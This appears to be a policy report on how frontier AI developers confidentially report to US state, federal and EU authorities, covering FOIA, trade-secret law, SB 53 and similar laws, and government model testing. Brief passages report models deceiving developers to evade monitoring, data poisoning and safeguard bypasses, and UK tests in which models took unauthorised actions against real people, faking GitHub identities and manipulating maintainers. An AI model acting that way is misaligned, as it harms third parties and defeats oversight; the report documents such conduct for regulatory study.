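# Confidential reporting by frontier AI developers to governments: lessons from merger, drug and export regulation

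## Why developers file in confidence, and how the law protects business secrets

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments want to know what these models can do, because some of their abilities, such as finding flaws in software or giving advice on biology, could help people cause serious harm. The developers hold most of the evidence, including the results of their own safety tests, logs of what went wrong, details of their computer security, and the methods and data behind each model. They often use a new model in-house before releasing it, so outsiders may not know it exists. An agency relies on what the developer hands over, voluntarily or under a legal duty, and has few ways to tell whether anything is missing.

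A confidential channel lets a company give a government body information that the body may not freely pass on or publish. Companies that plan mergers, seek approval for drugs or export sensitive technology have used these channels for decades. Secrecy keeps the information away from people who would misuse it, and it may make a company more willing to report bad news. But it also prevents outsiders from checking what the company reported or what the government did about it.

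### Who could misuse a developer's report

Rivals would look first for training methods. Developers depend heavily on trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that copyright and patents suit their work poorly. Copyright requires a human author, and a model's weights, the numbers that a training run produces, come out of a mathematical process without one. Patents fit badly because much of the progress comes from better data selection, bigger computing budgets and accumulated know-how. Unlike a patent, a trade secret does not survive publication, so a single public release can permanently end the developer's legal protection.

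Attackers want to know which safeguards failed and how the company stores its weights. Even a general account of how a developer gathers data can help someone plant manipulated documents online for the next model to learn from, an attack that Musser describes, known as data poisoning. A legal ban on publication does little to stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into the agency's files. Protection against that depends on the agency's security and on how much detail the developer puts in the file.

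Litigants such as injured customers, shareholders or another regulator would search test results and incident logs for proof that the company knew of a danger. A judge may order a party to produce a document that the public cannot request, so a company worried about lawsuits also needs a limit on how others may use the report against it. Journalists would read the same pages on the public's behalf, which would mostly embarrass the company. Embarrassment is the weakest reason for secrecy, since what embarrasses a developer is often what the public has most reason to know.

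One document can raise all of these problems. Suppose a developer reports that testers found a prompt that bypassed a model's safeguards. The report might contain the prompt, which an attacker could use; the change in training that fixed the fault, which a rival could copy; and the date on which staff first noticed the fault, which a plaintiff's lawyer could use in a lawsuit.

### Four kinds of reporting

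"Reporting to the government" covers at least four different acts:

- Pre-notification is a duty to tell an agency about a planned act, such as the release of a model, before carrying it out. A waiting period usually follows.
- Periodic reporting is a duty to file at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened.
- Incident reporting follows a specific event that meets a set definition. The information runs one way, from the company to the authority, within a fixed time and usually under a legal duty.
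- Voluntary information sharing needs no triggering event. Companies and agencies exchange findings as they go, and each side expects to learn something.

The descriptions of incident reporting and information sharing follow *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The brief also distinguishes both from incident response, which means containing an incident and recovering from it. The distinction matters because an agency can be good at collecting reports but have nobody able to act on them.

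Confusing these acts causes practical problems. The Forum argues that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing forum can trigger a duty to report. It would leave near-misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels, and it objects to deadlines so short that a company must explain the cause of an incident before finding it. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file, so its preference for narrow definitions is unsurprising. Its concern that too many trivial reports would make the serious ones hard to find is still fair.

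The Forum's practice shows how narrow voluntary sharing can be. Its members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information on flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The exchange began among the companies, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to include governments.

### Exemption 4 and the meaning of "confidential"

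Once a report reaches a US federal agency, anyone may request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release it unless one of the Act's listed exemptions applies. Exemption 4, for business secrets, covers trade secrets, as well as "commercial or financial information" from a person outside the government if that information is "privileged or confidential".

Congress did not define "confidential". In 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, set out a test in *National Parks*. Information counted as confidential only if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. Other courts adopted versions of the test, and for decades companies had to argue about how much a disclosure would harm them.

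In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food-stamp payments from 2005 to 2010. The department released the stores' names and addresses but withheld the amounts. The district court accepted that releasing them could cause the retailers some competitive harm, but it ordered disclosure because it could not find that the harm would be substantial. The department chose not to appeal, so a grocers' trade association took up the case and won.

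Writing for the majority, Justice Gorsuch relied on the ordinary meaning of "confidential" when Congress passed FOIA in 1966, and identified two possible conditions. The owner must keep the information private in practice, and the government may also need to have given some assurance of secrecy. The grocers met both conditions, so the Court did not decide whether information loses its protection when a company hands it over without any assurance. The vote was 6–3, with Justice Breyer writing for the three who disagreed in part (SCOTUSblog, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, 2019). By the majority's account, they would have kept a requirement to show some harm, but one less strict than the old one.

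For an AI developer, the decision makes Exemption 4 much easier to use. The company must show that it keeps its test results private, but it need not prove that a rival would profit from them. It would also be wise to get the agency's promise of confidentiality in writing. That promise may hold even alongside public commitments to openness. *When Algorithms Meet Regulators*, by the law firm Baker Botts, cites a 2023 D.C. Circuit ruling that broad commitments to "transparency" did not cancel a company's expectation of confidentiality. Whether the filing was voluntary should also matter less than before. The D.C. Circuit had not applied the harm test to voluntary submissions since 1992, and the Supreme Court saw no good reason to give the word "confidential" two meanings. A requester could still argue that some material, such as a log of a model's misbehaviour, is not "commercial" information.

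### What stops an agency from releasing a secret

Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold a document but does not oblige it to. In the food-stamp case, the newspaper argued that winning would therefore not help the grocers, because the department could still publish the figures. In response, the Court relied on the government's statement that it would not publish them.

The car maker Chrysler, a government contractor, sued to stop a defence agency from releasing reports the company had filed on its employment practices. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) is "purely a disclosure statute" and gives a company no right to block a release. Chrysler had more success under a second law, the Trade Secrets Act.

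That act, section 1905 of *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for federal officers or employees to disclose, in ways "not authorized by law", what they learn on the job about a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or finances. Offenders lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. According to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual, a prosecutor must also prove that the employee knew the information was confidential. The act covers federal personnel and a few special categories of people but not state officials, so a developer that files with a state must rely on state law.

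The act's protection depends on what counts as "authorized by law". In Chrysler's case the defence agency relied on Labor Department regulations that favoured disclosure. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that a properly issued substantive regulation can authorize disclosure, but held that these regulations did not qualify. An agency with a clear grant of power from Congress could therefore issue a rule allowing it to release secrets in its files, and a release under that rule would not be a crime. Baker Botts warns that new transparency rules for AI could allow the release of secrets that developers believe are safe.

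A company that wants to stop an agency from releasing information it filed has to bring a "reverse-FOIA" suit under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions. The court reviews the decision based on the agency's own record, as the Third Circuit confirmed in *Chrysler Corp. v. Schlesinger* (1979) after the Supreme Court sent the case back. So a developer has good reason, when it files, to mark its secrets and explain why they are secret. It also has to learn of the request in time, as the grocers did because the department alerted them.

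### When publication is a taking of property

The Constitution also protects business secrets. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be such property. The case concerned data that pesticide makers had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register their products. According to Musser, for the period in which the statute promised secrecy, the EPA could not use one company's data to approve a competitor's product without paying for the data.

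The company lost where the statute made no such promise. The court reasoned that if an applicant knows the conditions on which it submits data, and those conditions serve a legitimate government interest, handing over the data in return for a registration "can hardly be called a taking" (quoted by Baker Botts). The outcome depends largely on what the company could reasonably expect when it filed.

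There is little later case law. A court first asks whether the government has eliminated all economic use of the property. If not, it weighs the loss of value, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Musser finds only one case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. The First Circuit rejected a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

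The two Supreme Court decisions give the designer of a reporting channel one reason to promise secrecy and one reason not to. After *Argus Leader*, a promise of secrecy makes it easier for an agency to resist public records requests. After *Monsanto*, the same promise gives the developer a claim to compensation if a later government decides to publish the file. Musser suggests that lawmakers who may want to publish should decline to promise secrecy from the start, and should set up arbitration over compensation, as the pesticide law did. Musser also reports an objection from some scholars, who think it is unconstitutional to make a company give up its secrets to get a licence.

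### xAI's suit against California

A current case tests these doctrines on an AI law, though that law requires publication rather than confidential filing. California's AB 2013 requires generative AI developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve listed topics such as the sources of the datasets and the dates of collection. The law has no exception for trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company claimed that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow.

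xAI's takings claim looked weak early on. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, grants that xAI probably has valuable secrets about how to use data, but doubts that a summary would reveal them. A company with a new rule for filtering data can disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case proceeds. He criticised xAI's pleading on its takings claim as "generalized, abstract", in a passage quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). He accepted, however, that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, so a developer that described its own secrets in detail might do better. xAI came closer on its speech claim. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the judge saw a "distinct possibility"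 that this claim would succeed, but xAI had to show that success was likely.

Judge Bernal classed AB 2013 as a duty to speak to the public rather than report to the government. Under a 2025 precedent of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, duties to speak to the public generally face the strictest First Amendment test unless the speech is commercial. Bernal thought this speech was probably commercial and applied a middle standard. A filing that only an agency reads would at least avoid the category that attracts the strictest test. It would also preserve the trade secret for as long as the agency kept it confidential. Hattingh concedes to xAI that disclosure to regulators might meet part of the public interest.

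The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The duty to publish remains in force, and the lower-court case is on hold.

A broad ruling for xAI on speech grounds could affect more than training data disclosure. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists three laws with transparency duties for AI developers as at risk: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The campaigners Transformer interviewed, however, expect California to win. Nine days before the hearing, the same appeals court let California require companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions but temporarily blocked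 the duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

### Case-by-case exemptions and closed classes

A developer deciding how frank to be in a report wants to know who will be able to read it in five years. Under Exemption 4 it can't be sure, because an official judges whether each part of the report is commercial and confidential only after someone requests it, and a court may later disagree. The agency may also decline to contest disclosure, as the Department of Agriculture did.

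A legislature can decide in advance to keep a whole class of filings confidential. FOIA has a separate exemption for records that another statute orders an agency to withhold. Baker Botts notes that federal law bars the Food and Drug Administration from revealing methods of drug production, but allows the National Transportation Safety Board to publish accident data even when they include trade secrets. The federal merger statute makes merging companies' notices confidential, and SB 53 exempts the incident reports that developers send to California from the state's public records law. Under exemptions like these, an official only has to determine what type of document a record is. Pages that contain no secrets are withheld too, and a journalist who suspects there are many of them cannot argue in court that they fail a test of confidentiality.

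## What state and European laws make frontier developers report

Four laws require frontier developers to report to a public authority: the EU AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The EU requirements have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as do some of the requirements in Illinois.

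The three state laws closely resemble each other. California's came first, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits it with inspiring the other two. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In each state, developers publish some documents and file others confidentially.

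### Who SB 53 covers and what they publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later changes, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run. The act defines a "large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year (archive copy in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

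Most of the duties fall on large developers. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. In that incident, the model must have helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The framework must cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside evaluators, but the act sets no standard for any of them. It "simply requires developers to explain" their approach, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for California legislators.

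A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Smaller developers need only list basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Giving a model to an outside body mainly for testing does not count as release, so a developer can let a government laboratory examine a model without publishing a report.

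The developer may redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not require it to send that version to the state, so officials see only what the public sees. They would probably learn of an excessive redaction only through a lawsuit or an employee's complaint.

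### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models. These summaries are the state's main source of information on models that a company uses but has not released. They are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another "reasonable schedule" and tells OES in writing. The law does not expressly allow OES to reject that schedule.

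The clause requires a company to summarise any assessment it makes, but does not require it to make one. A company that skipped assessments could still break the law, because it must publish a framework describing how it assesses risks from internal use, and must follow that framework.

California nearly made this material public. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, published in July 2025 by Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, announced the amendments that turned SB 53 into a public transparency measure. That version would have required companies to publish risk assessments for models they used only in-house, which no major developer did at the time, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). By September lawmakers had removed those assessments from the public part of the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the change among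 several made "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

Under the September compromise, the public lost access to the assessments and the agency received only summaries of them. The compromise therefore lacked an often cited advantage of confidentiality, which is that an agency can see more than a company would ever publish.

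### Incident reports

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than OES. The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer can amend it later. The developer does not have to state the cause, so part of the Frontier Model Forum's objection to short deadlines does not apply.

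Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

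California requires developers to report deception by a model before any harm has occurred, but no other type of incident. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was injured, the developer would not normally have to report it to the state. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an earlier draft made unauthorised access to the weights reportable in itself. Lawmakers later limited some categories to events that "actually result in harm", in the words of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

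The act's whistleblower chapter defines "critical safety incident" more broadly than its reporting rules do, so a theft of weights also counts if it leads to loss of property. An employee could therefore be dealing with an incident that meets the whistleblower definition but that the company has no duty to report.

The definition has already drawn criticism. SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Wiener calls that omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI itself said that lawmakers should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Ziosi and colleagues also argue that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. On 18 November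 the state announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Separately, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions that decide which companies the act covers.

### Who can read what California receives

According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers file incident reports and internal-use summaries through a secure online portal, which the public can also use to report incidents. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports and may review the public's.

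SB 53 exempts both kinds of filing, and reports from employees, from the California Public Records Act. The state constitution requires the Legislature to justify such a limit on public access. In AGORA's text of the act, the Legislature says that publishing the filings could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. Its justification does not mention trade secrets, although other clauses of the act protect them.

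The exemption lets OES refuse a journalist's request, but the act contains no general ban on disclosure. OES must protect reports related to internal use from unauthorised access and restrict them to staff with a "specific need to know". These duties do not cover an incident report about a model in public use. The act sets no penalty for an official who leaks a filing, and the federal Trade Secrets Act does not supply one.

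OES or the state's Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, state agencies or the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer cannot veto the transfer, and the act does not entitle it to advance notice. Once a report reaches a federal agency, California's exemption no longer governs that copy, and the developer must rely on the exemptions in the federal Freedom of Information Act.

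The sharing clause does not mention internal-use summaries, so OES has no express power to forward them, even though they may contain the earliest warning about a dangerous model. A federal agency that wanted this information would be safer asking the developer directly.

From 1 January 2027 OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. With so few companies covered, readers could often guess which developer was behind an unusual incident, so OES may have to choose between a vague report and one that identifies the company.

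### False statements and penalties

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misstating their compliance with their own frameworks. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Neither ban specifies where the statement must appear, so both should apply to confidential filings as well as press releases.

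Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which can't exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a company below the revenue threshold must report incidents but faces no civil penalty under this clause if it doesn't. New York and Illinois copied this gap.

### How New York and Illinois differ

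Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed a replacement text in March 2026. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reports that the new version added reporting and registration duties and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to handle them. The new version also brought the law closer to California's, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it "closely mirrors" the New York and California laws.

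Illinois and New York use California's definition of a critical safety incident but set a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting one. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait for its investigation to finish. New York's 72 hours can start the same way. Both states also keep California's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. The shorter deadlines don't widen the range of events developers must report, so New York, like California, doesn't require them to report a theft of model weights that injures nobody.

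In Illinois, developers report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, and only the Attorney General can sue them for penalties. New York's office is part of a financial regulator and has broader powers than OES. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) allows the office to write rules that add reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. Developers also need its agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. Large developers must register with the office, name their main owners and share its running costs. Illinois has a similar registration system.

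New York gives its office more discretion than California does over sharing reports. The office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and it "may consider" the risks to trade secrets when doing so, whereas California's officials must consider them. Shared reports remain exempt from New York's public records law.

The exemption for internal-use summaries appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to reports made under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to file these summaries is in section 1422. Because section 1422 requires developers to file them "confidentially", a court would probably apply the exemption to them as its drafters intended, though a requester could still litigate the point.

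Of the three, only Illinois requires an annual independent audit. No other US jurisdiction imposes this duty, according to Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. The auditor can see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes. To protect its secrets, the developer may make the auditor work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The developer then publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report, and sends the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact what they see. Illinois therefore gives a private auditor a clearer right to the full documents than it gives its own agency.

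The audits and the published frameworks start in January 2028, a year after registration. The clause on incident reports has no start date of its own, so it applies from the date the act takes effect.

### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act covers more models and a wider range of risks and harms than any state law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The EU threshold is a tenth of the three states' threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The European rules cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as dangers such as large-scale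 manipulation.

Developers report to the Commission's AI Office. Article 52 of the act gives them two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the computing threshold or they know that it will. The notice can therefore arrive before training ends, earlier than anything California requires. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and to hand it over on request. Article 55 also requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

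The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer gives the AI Office its safety framework and, by the time it releases a model, a detailed report on the model's risks and safeguards. It must submit both documents unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The developer publishes summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information.

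California takes nearly the opposite approach to the same documents. A developer there publishes a redacted framework and doesn't have to give the state a fuller copy. In the EU, the regulator reads the full text, but the public may see only a summary.

The Code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
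- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A theft of weights is thus reportable even if it injures nobody.

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. Unlike the state laws, Article 78 does not exempt a whole class of filings from public records law. Under the EU's general rules on access to documents, the Commission can refuse a request that would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there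 is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Developers that report to the Commission therefore face some of the same uncertainty as those that rely on Exemption 4 in the United States.

Under the act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer, run its own evaluations of a model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

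| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving agency | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
| Regular filings | Internal-use summaries, every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | The same, but the office must agree to another schedule | The same as New York, plus a redacted audit report each year | Safety framework and a report on each model |
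| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Secrecy duty under Article 78 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
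| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

### How federal law could displace the state channels

The Trump administration wants a national framework that overrides state AI laws. CSIS notes that an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge those laws in court, and that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to pre-empt them. SB 53 already does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

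The state laws also let developers report through a federal channel instead. OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that opts in then meets its incident-reporting duty by following the federal standard, and breaks state law if it doesn't. California could therefore make voluntary federal guidance binding on any company that opts in, but the state might never receive the reports. New York requires developers that use this option to send its office a copy of each report at the same time. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if the standard also requires independent audits.

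## What developers share with government testers by agreement

Federal officials learn about frontier models mainly through voluntary agreements with developers. Under these agreements, a developer usually gives officials access to a model so they can run their own tests. Officials may then find something that the developer missed or would have left out of a written report. But they can't learn from testing one model how well the company guards its weights or what other models its staff are using.

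### The 2023 reporting order and the first agreements

For nearly fifteen months, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government. Signed on 30 October 2023, it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to disclose training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later adopted. They also had to share the results of their safety tests, according to CGTN (2026). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Biden had created the duty without a vote in Congress, so Trump could end it on his first day back in office.

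In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and they outlasted the change of president. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but kept its core mission (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House announced on 29 September (*Fact Sheet*, 2026).

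### What CAISI receives from developers

On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies with such agreements to five. MeriTalk reports that it had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the new agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

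CAISI can test the three companies' models before and after release. Developers may also supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. If a tester asks the public version of a model for help with a cyberattack and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguard worked on that occasion. Testing a version without the safeguard shows what the model could do for someone who bypassed it. That version would also be more dangerous than the public one if it were stolen or leaked.

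NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* leads only unclassified evaluations, according to its web page. The page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks the centre studies, but not deception by a model, which California requires developers to report in some cases. The centre also works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies to develop and run tests. Several agencies may therefore handle a model that a developer supplied to one.

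It is unclear who owns the findings or how much of them CAISI may publish. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. General law settles only part of the question. FOIA's Exemption 4 covers only information from outside the government, so it arguably does not cover a score that CAISI's staff produce in their own test, unless the score would reveal something the developer supplied. The Trade Secrets Act covers more, because it applies to what officials learn on the job. It would probably protect a log showing how a safeguard works, but it is less clear whether it would protect a bare statement that a model can write working attack code. A careful developer would want the agreement to say who decides what can be published.

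Under the agreements, companies also largely choose which models to share. A developer that withheld a model from CAISI would not break any federal reporting law.

### Testing by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, also tests developers' models. It is no clearer who owns its findings, but UK AISI does publish results that embarrass the companies. In July 2026 it ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access and with key cyber safeguards switched off. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to manipulate the people who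 maintain real software projects.

UK AISI traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours. Its researchers did not fully understand why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets, and the institute began building new network controls and live monitoring. By early August, it had named both models and given a figure for each. Either its agreements allowed this disclosure or the companies consented to it.

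The tester's own choices, including the open internet connection, helped cause this incident. The American state laws place the duty to report on developers, so they would not require a government laboratory to report an accident during its own tests.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for early access to models. It put three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

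The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that passes a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Under the order's wording, a model dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify.

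California and the EU set their thresholds in computing operations, which developers can count themselves, but the NSA's test is classified, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A developer that wants to know whether its model qualifies therefore has to ask, and the framework is meant to let it ask during the model's development.

A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It could offer a shorter period, such as a week. Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the date when the first outside organisations receive the model. Several press accounts instead describe a review before public release, which comes later. The government helps to choose the partners, who are supposed to use their early access to improve the security of critical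 infrastructure.

This access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, protection of intellectual property, use, and nondisclosure. The order leaves their content to the framework. Rules on cybersecurity and insider risk would guard against hackers and disloyal officials. A limit on use could stop an agency that tests a model from also using it in its own operations. A nondisclosure rule could provide the written promise of secrecy that makes Exemption 4 easier to invoke.

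However, a promise in the framework may be hard to enforce because, under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government or its officials. If someone at an agency leaked a developer's test results, the company would have to rely on a separate contract or hope that prosecutors brought a case under the Trade Secrets Act.

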